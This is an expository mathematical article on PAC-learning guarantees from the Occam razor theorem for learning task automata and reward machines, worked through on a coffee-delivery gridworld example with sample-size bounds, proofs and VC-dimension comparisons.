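# Occam's razor theorem for learned automata: sample sizes, algorithms, and what they guarantee about a reinforcement-learning task

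## Task automata, traces and approximate correctness

A task automaton is a finite-state machine that reads the events of one episode in order and classifies the episode as a success or failure. In reinforcement learning, where an agent improves its behaviour through reward, researchers use these machines to specify tasks whose reward depends on earlier events, such as picking up an object before delivering it. They either write the machine by hand or have a program build it from recorded episodes labelled as successes or failures. The program usually looks for the smallest machine that reproduces every label.

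This produces m labelled recordings and a small automaton that fits them all, but the automaton may still be wrong about the next recording. The Occam theorem, from *Occam's razor* (1987) by Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, gives a number of recordings that is enough for such an automaton to be probably approximately correct.

### A coffee errand

A common test environment in this field is an office on a 12-by-9 grid, which goes back to *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018). The agent moves one cell at a time. Its task is to get coffee from a cell with a coffee machine and bring it to a cell marked as the office, without stepping on cells that hold decorations, which would break.

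A trace is the finite sequence of event symbols recorded in one episode. The errand uses four symbols: c (the agent picks up coffee), o (it reaches the office), d (it steps on a decoration) and e (anything else). *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) describes a short episode in which the agent steps left onto the coffee machine, steps back, and walks down two cells into the office. In these four symbols, and counting the starting cell, the trace is e c e e o. In the paper's formal definition, each entry of a trace is a set of events. The office has eight kinds of mark, including mail and four lettered spots, so a machine for it has 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs. Four symbols are enough for the errand because each cell has at most one mark, and the mail and lettered spots don't affect the errand.

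A trace is a success if it has an o after a c and no d before that o. Events after the delivery do not matter, so c o d is also a success. The reward depends on more than the agent's position, because an agent in the office receives 1 if it has coffee and 0 if it does not.

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has n states, one of them the starting state, and k input symbols. For each state and symbol it has exactly one next state, and each state is either accepting or rejecting. The DFA accepts a trace if the last symbol leaves it in an accepting state. For the errand, n = 4 and k = 4. The automaton stays in "start" until it reads coffee or a decoration. Coffee moves it to "has coffee", and from there the office moves it to "done". A decoration moves it from "start" or "has coffee" to "broken". It never leaves "done" or "broken".

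| State | c | o | d | e | Verdict if the trace ends here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | has coffee | start | broken | start | reject |
| has coffee | has coffee | done | broken | has coffee | reject |
| done | done | done | done | done | accept |
| broken | broken | broken | broken | broken | reject |

On the trace c e e o, the automaton begins in "start", moves to "has coffee", stays there for two symbols, and finishes in "done".

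No DFA with three states accepts the same traces. Take the four short traces e, c, c o and d. With only three states available, two of them would have to end in the same state, and from a shared state any further symbols lead to the same verdict. But every pair comes apart:

- c o is a success and the other three are failures, so c o needs a state of its own.
- Adding o to each of e, c and d gives e o, c o and d o. Only c o is a success, so c cannot share a state with e or with d.
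- Adding c o to e and to d gives e c o, a success, and d c o, a failure.

The last step depends on a trace that continues after an accident. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes a version of the errand in which the episode ends as soon as the agent breaks a decoration. The trace d c o would then never occur, and a three-state automaton that returns to "start" on a d would classify every possible trace correctly. The fourth state shows up in data only if recording continues after the accident, as assumed in the four-state errand.

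### Reward machines, and why people learn them

A reward machine is a finite automaton whose transitions output rewards. The one for the errand outputs 1 on the transition from "has coffee" to "done" and 0 on every other transition. In *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019) single out machines like this one, which output 1 on entering a final state and 0 otherwise, as a practically relevant special case. The total reward from such a machine is 1 exactly when the corresponding DFA accepts, so a DFA can replace the reward machine. General reward machines can output any real numbers.

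The kind of label also matters. Xu and colleagues record the reward at every step, which in effect labels every prefix of the trace as well as the whole trace. Parac and colleagues give each trace one of three labels: goal, dead end or incomplete. A plain DFA label merges the last two. It marks both e e c (coffee in hand, episode over) and c e d (decoration broken) as failures, so the learner has to work out from other traces that only e e c could have been continued to the goal.

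In early work on reward machines, a person wrote the machine and gave it to the agent, which could then learn each stage of the task separately. Xu and colleagues argue that in practice the machine is often not known in advance, and that even a known reward function can be awkward to write in this form. Their method alternates between training the agent and inferring a new machine whenever an episode contradicts the current one. In a simulated driving task, it reached optimal behaviour within 100,000 training steps, while two baselines without an inferred machine still earned almost no reward after as many as two million. They prove that the method reaches an optimal policy in the limit if episodes are long enough and the machine inferred at each round is minimal, but not how good the machine is after a given number of traces.

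Memory is another reason, because an agent that sees only the room it is in needs some record of what it saw before, and the current state of a reward machine can serve as that record. In *Learning Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues (2021) learn machines for this purpose and warn that a machine can be too small to help. In their "cookie domain", pressing a button makes a cookie appear in one of two rooms, and the agent earns 1 for eating it. Since "ate a cookie" is an event, a machine with a single state predicts every reward correctly, which is enough for a learner that only has to predict labels, but it doesn't help the agent remember where the cookie might be.

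### Fitting the sample

An automaton is consistent with a sample if it gives every trace in the sample its observed label. Suppose the sample has one success, e c e e o, and two failures, e e c and c e d. The four-state automaton is consistent with this sample, and so is a two-state automaton that starts in a rejecting state and moves permanently to an accepting state at the first o.

A minimal automaton has the fewest states of any automaton consistent with the sample. The two-state automaton is minimal here because a one-state automaton would either accept every trace or reject every trace. But it is wrong about the errand, because it accepts o alone, where the agent arrives empty-handed, and it accepts d c o. Another two-state automaton, which accepts exactly the traces ending in o, is also minimal. It fits the same three traces but disagrees with the first about c o e. Whether an automaton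 is minimal depends on the sample, and a sample of three traces constrains the automaton only weakly.

The other extreme is a lookup table. Kearns and Vazirani (1994), in the textbook chapter *Occam's Razor*, point out that a learner can always be consistent with its sample by storing it and giving an arbitrary answer, say "failure", to everything else. A DFA can do this with one state for each distinct beginning of a recorded trace, plus one for any trace that leaves the recorded paths. The three traces above have 11 distinct beginnings, counting the empty one, so this DFA has twelve states. A new trace usually adds more.

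Such a table's fit to the sample is no evidence that it labels other traces correctly. The shortest successful delivery, c o, ends in the twelfth state, which rejects, but the table would fit the sample equally well if that state accepted. The four-state automaton doesn't add states as the sample grows, so each further trace it labels correctly is one it could have got wrong. The Occam theorem turns this difference into a bound.

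Some deterministic machine is consistent with the data unless the data contradict themselves. If the same events earned a reward once but not another time, no deterministic machine can reproduce both records. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) raises this problem for noisy rewards. It also warns that even without a contradiction, the inferred machine tends to grow impractically large as it fits the noise, which in effect turns it into a lookup table.

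### Error, epsilon and delta

Any claim about new traces needs an assumption about where they come from. Here, the traces in both the sample and the later test are drawn independently from the same probability distribution D, called the trace distribution. For the errand, D might be the distribution of traces that one fixed agent produces in one fixed office. The error of an automaton is the probability that it mislabels a new trace drawn from D.

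The two-state automaton that waits for the first o errs exactly on traces that contain an o but no proper delivery. If those make up 10 in 100 traces under D, its error is 0.10. If a different agent reaches o empty-handed in 40 of every 100 episodes and never fails in the other ways, the same automaton has an error of 0.40, because error depends on the distribution of traces. The lookup table classifies every trace it has stored correctly, but it does poorly on new ones. If 30 in 100 traces under D are successes and long traces rarely repeat exactly, a table that answers "failure" by default has an error close to 0.30, about the same as rejecting every trace without using any data.

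Epsilon (ε) is the largest error the user will tolerate. With ε = 0.05, the two-state automaton is not good enough for the first agent, because its error is 0.1. The learner can't rule it out until the sample includes a trace that the automaton gets wrong. The chance that 20 independent traces include none is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, and with 50 traces it is about 0.5%. Delta (δ) is the tolerated probability that the learner returns an automaton with error above ε because the sample lacked such traces. These percentages are for one faulty automaton, but a guarantee has to cover every faulty automaton that the learner might return.

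A learner is probably approximately correct (PAC) if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it returns an automaton with error at most ε. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, at least 99% of samples of the required size lead to an automaton that mislabels at most 5% of new traces. The 99% applies to the procedure of drawing a sample and learning from it. Any particular automaton it returns either meets the 5% limit or does not, and the sample alone is not enough to tell which.

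Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989), in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, give an example small enough to compute by hand. A man is of "medium build" if he weighs between 150 and 185 pounds and stands between 5'4" and 6'0", which defines a rectangle in the plane of weight and height. The learner doesn't know these limits. It sees randomly chosen men, each marked as medium build or not, and returns the tightest rectangle around the positive cases. That rectangle always lies inside the true one, so it can err only in the margin between the two. To bound the error, we place a strip of probability ε/4 just inside each side of the true rectangle. If the sample has a man in every strip, the error is below ε, and (4/ε) ln(4/δ) examples ensure this with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, 480 men are enough, whatever the distribution of heights and weights.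 This argument uses the sides of the rectangle, which an automaton doesn't have, so the Occam theorem relies on counting the candidate automata instead.

### Origins

The framework comes from Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). He asked which classes of concepts a machine could provably learn, in a feasible number of steps, from examples drawn from an arbitrary distribution D. The learner could also ask an oracle whether a given case was an instance of the concept. Valiant used a single parameter h where later authors use ε and δ, though he remarked that two parameters would be more precise. With probability at least 1 − 1/h, the learner had to find a program that missed at most a fraction 1/h of the positive cases and accepted no negative ones. His concepts were Boolean formulas. Automata belonged to an older line of research on inferring formal grammars from examples, which he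 named as the closest to his own in rigour.

Three years later Blumer and colleagues connected this model with simplicity in a paper for *Information Processing Letters*. They showed that a method that quickly finds a nearly minimum hypothesis consistent with any sequence of observations is also a learning algorithm in Valiant's sense. Allowing a nearly minimum hypothesis matters for automata because finding the true minimum can be very hard. In 1989 the same four authors stated the condition in terms of compression, requiring the hypothesis to explain the sample and be sufficiently more compact than the sample itself. Board and Pitt proved a partial converse in 1990, that for many classes whatever is learnable can be learned by a compressing algorithm of this kind. In their proof the size of the hypothesis depended on δ, a limitation that Keinath-Esmail (2023) removed in *On the equivalence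 of Occam algorithms*.

The name "Occam algorithm" also dates from 1987, and it has encouraged broad interpretations of the theorems. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, a philosophy of science paper, observes that the original articles and the textbooks could easily lead readers to think these theorems justify Occam's razor itself, though only within the PAC setting. That setting already assumes noise-free labels and examples drawn independently from one distribution.

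## The Occam theorem and its proof

An automaton with an error of 0.10 has about a 0.5% chance of fitting 50 independent traces. If a learner searches through 1,000 such automata, on average about five of them fit all 50 traces, and the learner may return any of the five. It takes 110 traces to bring that average below 0.01, compared with 44 for a single automaton. Searching through a thousand times as many candidates therefore requires only two and a half times as many traces, and the theorem relies on this slow growth.

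### The finite-class theorem

The simplest form of the theorem concerns a finite hypothesis class H with |H| automata. If the sample has

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

traces, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every automaton in H that is consistent with the sample has error at most ε. Blumer and colleagues proved this in a few lines in 1989, and credited the result to their own 1987 paper and to Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of statistical learning theory.

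The proof begins with a single automaton h whose error is greater than ε. By definition, h labels a trace drawn from D correctly with probability less than 1 − ε. The proof assumes noiseless labels. If some recorded labels were wrong, a mismatch between h and the record would no longer mean that h had made a mistake, and H might contain no automaton that fits the record. Sakakibara points out in *Occam Algorithms for Learning from Noisy Examples* that the original results depend strongly on this assumption.

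Since the m traces are drawn independently from D, the probabilities multiply, and the chance that h labels all of them correctly is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). This step fails without independence because, for example, fifty copies of one trace would test h only once.

The last step uses the union bound to cover all the faulty automata together. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, even if the events are dependent. H has at most |H| faulty automata, so the probability that any of them fits the sample is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ and taking logarithms gives the bound on m.

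The sample-size formula is valid only if the class H was fixed before the data were collected. Suppose a learner stores the sample in a lookup table and afterwards declares that H contained only this table. Then ln|H| = 0, and for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 the formula gives a sample size of only 93 traces. But such a table can have an error close to 0.30, as in the coffee errand. A different sample would have produced a different table, so H should have included every table the learner might have built.

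The theorem also requires the returned automaton to be consistent with the sample. It doesn't require the true task automaton to be in H, because the proof uses only the returned automaton's consistency. In practice, though, we usually expect H to contain a consistent automaton because we assume it contains the true one, an assumption known as realizability. The consistency requirement can be relaxed slightly. In the textbook chapter *Occam's Razor*, Kearns and Vazirani consider a learner that may mislabel up to a fraction ε/2 of its sample. A hypothesis with error of at least ε does that well with probability at most e^(−εm/16), so the same argument works with 16 times as many traces.

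For the coffee errand, H is the set of all four-state transition tables over the four symbols. Each table has 16 entries, each naming one of four states in 2 bits, plus 4 bits to mark the accepting states. The total is 36 bits, so H contains 2³⁶ tables, about 69 billion. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the bound is (24.95 + 4.61)/0.05, which rounds up to 592 traces. Using (1 − ε)^m directly, instead of the slightly larger e^(−εm), lowers it to 577.

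Higher confidence requires relatively few extra traces because δ appears only inside a logarithm. Cutting δ from one in a hundred to one in a million raises the requirement from 592 to 776 traces. Cutting ε from 0.05 to 0.01, with δ kept at one in a hundred, multiplies the requirement by five, to 2,956.

### Where simplicity comes in

The guarantee covers every consistent automaton in H at once, so it doesn't depend on how the learner chooses among them. The proof uses only the number of automata in H, not their size. A list of 1,000 twelve-state automata, fixed in advance, would give the same bound as a list of 1,000 two-state ones.

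The philosopher Daniel Herrmann objected in 2020 that if only the number of hypotheses matters, an "Anti-Occam" algorithm that considers just the most complex hypotheses should learn equally well, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer simple ones. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* disputes his algorithm but accepts most of his conclusion. In a class with no upper limit on length, no hypotheses are the most complex. The restricted class must also include the target, which nobody knows. Because length has a lower limit of zero, a learner can start with the shortest descriptions and raise the maximum length until the class includes the target. An arbitrary list of hypotheses offers no such procedure. On this account, simplicity is a practical way to organise the search, and the theorem is not evidence that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true.

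That seems right for task automata. The guarantee would apply to any of the 1,000 twelve-state automata that fits the sample. But if someone picked them at random, probably none would fit several hundred traces of a real task. Small automata are useful when there is independent reason to think the task needs few states.

### Outputs that grow with the sample

A learner that always finds the smallest consistent automaton never returns one larger than the target. But finding the smallest can take too long, and a faster learner may return a larger automaton whose size depends on the number of traces it fits. The length form of the theorem allows for this dependence.

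Let s be the length of an instance (here, a trace) multiplied by the size of the target in bits. An Occam algorithm is a learner that, given m examples labelled by the target, returns a consistent hypothesis of at most

s^α · m^β bits,

where α ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ β < 1 are constants. It is efficient if its running time is at most a polynomial in the instance length, the target size and m. This is the definition of Kearns and Vazirani. For the "nearly minimum" hypothesis of the 1987 paper *Occam's Razor*, *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* gives a limit of ℓ^c · m^β bits, where ℓ is the length of the target's description and c is at least 1. (Several of these papers write α for the exponent of m. Here it is always β.)

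The condition β < 1 makes the output a compressed version of the labels. The automaton and the m unlabelled traces together determine all m labels, so an automaton that takes fewer than m bits records the labels in less space than listing them would.

The sample size follows from the finite-class theorem. Let B = s^α · m^β. There are 2^B descriptions of B bits, and counting the shorter ones as well adds less than one bit. The class now depends on m, but not on which traces the sample happens to include, so it still counts as fixed in advance. The theorem then requires

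εm ≥ s^α · m^β · ln 2 + ln(1/δ).

Here m is on both sides. It is enough for each term on the right to be at most half of εm. The second term gives m ≥ (2/ε) ln(1/δ). For the first, dividing by m^β leaves m^(1−β) ≥ (2 ln 2) s^α/ε, and taking the root gives

m ≥ ((2 ln 2) s^α / ε)^(1/(1−β)).

A sample that satisfies both conditions is large enough. *Sharpening Occam's Razor*, by Li, Tromp and Vitányi, gives the length-based theorem with these constants. Kearns and Vazirani leave the constant unspecified and add the two terms instead of taking the larger. For fixed α and β, the sample size bound is polynomial in s, 1/ε and ln(1/δ), so an efficient Occam algorithm is also an efficient PAC learner.

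### What β costs

A polynomial sample size can still be enormous. Suppose the target is 36 bits long and the learner may return up to 36 · m^β bits, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. The middle column below lists the sample sizes found by solving the original inequality numerically, and the right-hand column lists those given by the closed formula.

| Output length in bits | Traces, solving the inequality | Traces, closed formula |
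|---|---|---|
| 36 (β = 0) | 592 | 999 |
| 36 · m^(1/4) | about 4,100 | about 10,000 |
| 36 · m^(1/2) | about 249,000 | about 996,000 |
| 36 · m^(0.9) | about 10²⁷ | about 10³⁰ |

With β = 1/2, the required sample is more than 400 times as large as with β = 0. With β = 0.9, it is too large for anyone to collect. The exponent 1/(1−β) also applies to the factor of 2 that came from splitting the inequality into halves, so at β = 0.9 that factor alone multiplies the answer by about a thousand. For a usable number, it is better to solve the inequality directly.

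Part of the reason is that the allowance requires compression only when the sample is large. An allowance of 36 · m^(1/2) bits is shorter than the list of m labels only once m exceeds 1,296. For 36 · m^(0.9), m must exceed 36¹⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁵ traces, and with fewer traces the learner may return a hypothesis longer than the list of labels.

At β = 1 the output grows in proportion to the sample, as a lookup table does, and more data may never help. If each new trace adds r bits to the output, the inequality becomes εm ≥ rm ln 2 + ln(1/δ), which has a solution only if r is below ε/ln 2. For ε = 0.05 that is about one bit for every 14 traces, and a lookup table adds far more. A learner with a very small r could meet this ε but would fail for a small enough ε, whereas any β below 1 works for every ε if the sample is large enough.

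Logarithmic growth requires far fewer traces than any of the powers in the table. Kearns and Vazirani give an example with conjunctions, which are rules such as "x₁ and not x₇" over a list of yes-or-no variables. Their learner starts with a long conjunction that fits the sample and then keeps only enough of its conditions to rule out all the negative examples. Choosing the fewest conditions is a set cover problem, which is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a fast method that always solves it. The learner instead repeatedly takes the condition that rules out the most remaining negatives. The resulting conjunction has at most about log m times as many conditions as the target. If an automaton learner had a similar guarantee and returned at most 36 · log₂ m bits, it would need about 6,400 traces, around 11 times the figure for a 36-bit output.

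These sample sizes are all sufficient for the worst output that the allowance permits. A learner with a poor β may still return a short automaton on a particular sample, but the length form does not reduce the required sample size when that happens. It also requires the user to know an upper bound on the target's size before deciding how many traces to collect.

### A bound for each automaton

The weighted form removes both problems by giving each automaton its own error bound, which depends on the length of its description. It needs a prefix code, which is a way of writing every automaton as a string of bits such that no string is the beginning of another. Someone has to choose the code before seeing the data. Let L(h) be the length of the codeword for h. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every automaton h consistent with the sample satisfies

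error(h) ≤ (L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

The proof changes one step of the finite-class argument. Instead of treating all automata alike, it divides the permitted failure probability δ among them and gives h the share δ · 2^(−L(h)). The shares add up to at most δ. To see why, toss a fair coin repeatedly and write down the results as bits. The string begins with the codeword for h with probability 2^(−L(h)), and since no codeword is the beginning of another, it can begin with at most one of them. The probabilities 2^(−L(h)) therefore sum to at most 1, even if the class is infinite. (This is Kraft's inequality.)

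We write ε(h) for the right-hand side of the bound. An automaton with error above ε(h) fits m independent traces with probability at most e^(−ε(h)m), which equals δ · 2^(−L(h)) by the formula for ε(h). Summing over all automata shows that the probability that any of them fits the sample while exceeding its own bound is at most δ. If H is finite and every codeword has length log₂|H|, this result is the finite-class theorem.

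A simple prefix code for automata over four symbols first writes the number of states n as n − 1 ones followed by a zero, and then writes the table. A two-state automaton takes 2 + 10 = 12 bits, a four-state one 4 + 36 = 40 bits, and a twelve-state one 12 + 204 = 216 bits. With 592 traces and δ = 0.01, the bounds on the error of a consistent automaton are:

- 2.2% for two states
- 5.5% for four states
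- 26% for twelve states

The four-state bound is slightly above 5% because of the 4 bits that encode the number of states. With those bits included, the user no longer has to know in advance that four states are enough. The learner can return whatever automaton it finds, and the user reads off the bound afterwards.

The 2.2% applies only if a two-state automaton fits. The one that waits for the first o has an error of 0.10, so it would fit 592 traces with probability 0.9⁵⁹², which is less than 10⁻²⁷. Short descriptions get tighter bounds because there are fewer of them, so there are fewer chances for one to fit by luck.

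### Counting labellings instead of automata

Counting automata can overstate the risk because |H| counts two automata separately even if they give the same labels to every trace that occurs. The VC dimension (named after Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis) avoids this by measuring how flexibly a class can label traces.

The VC dimension of a class is the largest number d of traces that the class can label in every possible way. One-state automata have d = 1. One accepts everything and the other rejects everything, so they can give a single trace either label but can't give two traces different labels. For a finite class H, d is at most log₂|H|, because labelling d traces in all 2^d ways takes at least 2^d automata. The four-state tables for the errand therefore have d ≤ 36. The class of all DFAs, with no limit on states, has infinite d, because a DFA can act as a lookup table that gives any finite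 set of distinct traces any labels.

Blumer and colleagues proved in 1989 that a class is learnable with a sample size that depends only on ε and δ if and only if its VC dimension is finite. (The result needs a mild technical condition, and excludes some trivial classes.) So no fixed number of traces is enough for all DFAs, and the sample size has to grow with the size of the target. For finite d, they showed that any learner whose output is in the class and fits the sample is a PAC learner with

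m ≥ max( (4/ε) log₂(2/δ), (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε) )

examples.

The union bound over automata no longer works, because H may be infinite. The proof gets around this with a second, imaginary sample of m traces from the same D:

1. Suppose some automaton with error above ε fits the real sample. On the second sample it makes more than εm mistakes on average, and for m ≥ 2/ε it makes at least εm/2 mistakes with probability above one half. The chance that a faulty automaton fits the real sample is therefore at most twice the chance that some automaton makes no mistakes on the first m traces and at least εm/2 on the second m.
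2. Fix the 2m traces and shuffle their order. For one particular set of mistakes, the chance that all of them land in the second half is at most 2^(−εm/2), much like the chance that a coin lands the same way εm/2 times in a row.
3. On 2m fixed traces, two automata that give the same labels also make the same mistakes. The union bound therefore needs only the number of different labellings that H can produce on 2m traces. If d is finite, this number is at most (2em/d)^d, where e is 2.718….

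Together, these steps show that the probability of failure is at most 2 · (2em/d)^d · 2^(−εm/2). As m increases, (2em/d)^d grows polynomially and 2^(−εm/2) shrinks exponentially, so a large enough sample brings the bound below any δ > 0.

For the errand, this bound is worse than the counting bound. With d = 36, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 46,000 traces, while the counting bound gives 592. Solving the final inequality numerically reduces the 46,000 to about 16,600. The true d may be below 36, but the formula gives 1,284 even for d = 1. Blumer and colleagues note that for finite classes the counting bound is often easier to use and slightly better.

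The VC bound is better when a class is very large but has a small VC dimension d. The paper's example is the class of rules that add up weighted yes-or-no variables and compare the total with a threshold. With n variables there are between 2^(n(n−1)/2) and 2^(n²) such rules, but d is at most n + 1. For n = 1,000 and the same ε and δ, the counting bound gives between 7 and 14 million examples, and the VC bound gives about 1.3 million.

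Occam algorithms can also be defined using VC dimension. For targets of size s and samples of size m, the set of hypotheses the algorithm can output must have VC dimension at most p(s) · m^β for some polynomial p. Substituting this bound for d in the sample-size formula gives the exponent 1/(1−β) again. This definition also covers hypotheses with real-valued parameters, such as rectangles in the plane, which have no finite description in bits.

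There are also lower bounds, which hold for every learner, however it works. In the 1989 paper, no learner can manage with fewer than

max( ((1−ε)/ε) ln(1/δ), d(1 − 2(ε(1−δ) + δ)) )

examples, for ε below one half. The first term comes from a rare but decisive trace. Suppose that in a fraction ε of episodes the agent breaks a decoration and then completes a delivery, as in d c o, and that in all other episodes it makes an ordinary delivery. Two automata that differ only on d c o look the same until that trace turns up, and the chance that it is missing from m episodes is (1 − ε)^m. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this term requires at least 88 traces.

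The second term comes from d equally likely traces that the class can label in every possible way. A learner that has seen m of them has no information about the labels of the rest, so it gets half of those wrong on average over all possible targets. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and others later improved this term to (d − 1)/(32ε), which grows as ε shrinks.

The errand therefore needs somewhere between 88 and 592 traces if the data may come from any D. Li and colleagues point out that the counting bound matches the lower bound up to a constant factor whenever log|H| is at most a constant times d. For such classes, every learner that fits its sample needs close to the optimal number of examples, so choosing more cleverly among the consistent hypotheses can't improve the worst case by much.

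### Descriptions that start from the target

Li and colleagues sharpen the length version differently. They replace the length of the output with its Kolmogorov complexity given the target, which is the length of the shortest program that prints the output when given the target as input. The learner doesn't need to know the target, because the program is used only in the proof, where its length limits how many different outputs are possible for a fixed target. The target is fixed before any traces are drawn, so a class defined in terms of it is too.

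Suppose we could prove that a learner always returns the errand's table with at most one of its 16 transitions changed. Each transition could be redirected to any of three other states, so there would be 16 × 3 + 1 = 49 possible outputs, including the unchanged table. The finite-class bound would fall from 592 traces to 170, even though each output still takes 36 bits to write down.

One of the paper's examples is DNA sequencing, modelled as learning a string of 3 billion letters from random fragments of 500 letters. Laboratories use a greedy program that repeatedly merges the two fragments with the largest overlap. The result is conjectured to be at most about twice as long as the true string (the proven limit at the time was four times), and in the length version of the theorem, the required number of fragments grows with this length. But the result takes little extra information to describe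 once the true string is given, because it splits into groups of overlapping fragments, and the positions of the first and last fragments of a group, plus how they overlap, determine the whole group. Using this shorter description reduces the required number of fragments by a factor of about seven.

The other example shows that the oldest learner for conjunctions can need fewer examples than the greedy set-cover method, contrary to what many researchers believed. The older learner starts with every possible condition and deletes those that a positive example contradicts, so it never deletes a condition that belongs to the target. If the target uses all but √n of the n variables, a description of the output only has to say whether each remaining variable appears as it is, appears negated or doesn't appear. This takes about 1.6√n bits, or 160 bits for n = 10,000. The sample size is then of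 the order of √n/ε, while the length version gives n/ε for both learners. The greedy method is still better for targets with few conditions.

Kolmogorov complexity is not computable, but the theorem needs only an upper bound on it, which can come from a proof about the learner. Proving such a bound is hard for automata because a small automaton that fits the data need not resemble the target. For example, neither of the two-state automata that fitted the errand's first three traces is a slightly edited version of the four-state table.

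## Counting automata to get a sample size

The finite-class theorem depends on the automata only through their number, |H|, and for DFAs that number is easy to work out. A transition table has kn entries, one for each state and symbol. Each entry names one of n states, so there are n^(kn) tables. Each state either accepts or rejects, which gives 2^n accepting sets. With the first state as the start,

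|H| = 2^n · n^(kn),

and a sample is large enough if

m ≥ (n ln 2 + kn ln n + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For the coffee errand, with n = 4, k = 4, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the three terms in the brackets are 2.8, 22.2 and 4.6, and the answer is again 592 traces. The largest term, 22.2, comes from the transitions. The class also includes every automaton with fewer than four states, because a smaller automaton can be given extra states that no trace reaches. All the sample sizes below use the same ε and δ and assume independent traces with correct labels.

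### Tables that differ only in names

Many of these tables describe the same behaviour. If we swap the names "done" and "broken" throughout the errand's table, every trace keeps its verdict. Two automata that agree on every trace have the same error and fit the same samples, so the union bound needs to count each behaviour only once. The start state keeps its name, and the other n − 1 states can take theirs in (n − 1)! orders, which leaves at most

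2^n · n^(kn) / (n − 1)!

behaviours. For the errand this divides the count by 6 and lowers the sample size from 592 to 556.

The division is valid only if every behaviour appears at least (n − 1)! times among the tables. This could fail for an automaton with spare states, since swapping two identical spare states gives the same table. Ishigami and Tani (1994), in *On the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimensions of finite automata with n states*, avoid this problem by arranging the spare states in a chain, where each state leads to the next and the last leads to itself. No trace reaches the chain, so the behaviour is unchanged. Each spare state now has its own position in the chain, so every renaming gives a different table.

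The formula still overcounts. *On the Number of Distinct Languages Accepted by Finite Automata*, by Domaratzki, Kisman and Shallit, gives computer counts of the behaviours for small cases. For four states and three symbols, the count is 26,659,656, while the formula gives about 44.7 million. For up to three states and four symbols, *Counting distinct n-state DFAs* (2024), a blog post with code, gives 1,353,214, while the formula gives 2,125,764. Using the exact count for that case would reduce the sample size from 384 to 375.

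A lower bound by Domaratzki and colleagues shows that an exact count of behaviours could not bring the errand's sample size of 556 below 493. They choose the transitions for one symbol, together with the accepting states, so that an automaton needs all n states just to classify traces made of that symbol alone. With four states there are 30 ways to do this. Every choice of transitions for the other symbols then produces a different behaviour, so there are at least 30 · 4¹² behaviours, or about 503 million.

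### An unknown number of states

The figure of 592 depends on knowing in advance that four states are enough. Without that knowledge, the guarantee has to cover automata of every size. We can do this by allotting δ/(n(n + 1)) of the permitted failure probability δ to the n-state automata. Since 1/(n(n + 1)) = 1/n − 1/(n + 1), these amounts sum to δ over all n ≥ 1. Marzouk (2020), in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, uses the same method with any weights that sum to at most 1.

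Weighting each number of states n by 1/(n(n + 1)) adds ln(n(n + 1)) to the numerator. For n = 4 this is ln 20, or about 3.0, which raises the 592 traces to 652 and the 556 to 616. This is the weighted form of the theorem with a different code for the number of states. The code that writes n as a row of ones and a zero requires slightly fewer traces for the errand, 647, but the number of traces it adds grows in proportion to n. At 20 states it adds 277 traces, compared with 121 for the weights 1/(n(n + 1)).

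The user doesn't have to fix the sample size in advance either. An automaton that has mislabelled one trace stays inconsistent however many traces follow. So if a faulty automaton fits the sample at a late stage, it also fitted the sample when its error bound first fell below its true error, and the proof already covers that moment. The user can therefore keep adding traces and rerunning the learner, and stop once the sample is large enough for the automaton the learner returns. With four symbols, and counting automata that differ only in their state names as one, the required sample is 267 traces for two states, 434 for three, 616 for four and 1,449 for eight.

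### Rewards on transitions

If a reward machine has two possible rewards, each of the kn entries in its table contains a next state and a reward, so there are (2n)^(kn) machines. For n = k = 4 that is 2⁴⁸ machines, and the sample size is 758. With ten possible rewards, the sample size is 1,273. A trace counts as an error if the machine predicts at least one of its rewards wrongly. The user has to list the possible rewards beforehand, because the class is infinite if rewards can take any real value.

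The comparison between 758 and 592 is misleading for the errand, though. Every reward after reaching "done" or "broken" is 0, so a reward machine can merge the two and needs only three states. With three states and two rewards, it needs only 523 traces.

### The alphabet

The number of symbols k multiplies the largest term in the formula. If a symbol can be any subset of p propositions (yes-or-no facts about the current step, such as "the agent is at the office"), there are 2^p symbols. With the same four states, the formula then gives about 3,700 traces at p = 5 and about 114,000 at p = 10.

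The task is the same in both cases, but the class is much larger with 1,024 symbols. A table over these symbols may send "office" and "office with mail" to unrelated states, so a trace with one of them provides no evidence about the other. A designer who knows more about the environment can rule out most of these tables before collecting any data.

In the office grid, at most one proposition is true at a time, so there are p + 1 possible symbols instead of 2^p. The errand has three propositions, so it has four symbols.

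We can also restrict the guards, the conditions under which an automaton moves from one state to another. Suppose each state has at most two guards, each naming one proposition and one next state. The automaton follows the first guard whose proposition is true, and otherwise stays where it is. With four states there are 4p possible guards, or 4p + 1 options counting an unused guard. Four states with two guards each therefore give at most 2⁴ · (4p + 1)⁸ automata. The errand's automaton is one of them. From "has coffee", for example, it moves to "broken" on a decoration, to "done" at the office, and otherwise stays put.

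| Propositions | Traces, all 2^p symbols | Traces, one proposition at a time | Traces, two guards per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,035 | 592 | 558 |
| 5 | 3,697 | 813 | 635 |
| 8 | 28,539 | 1,146 | 707 |
| 10 | 113,713 | 1,368 | 742 |

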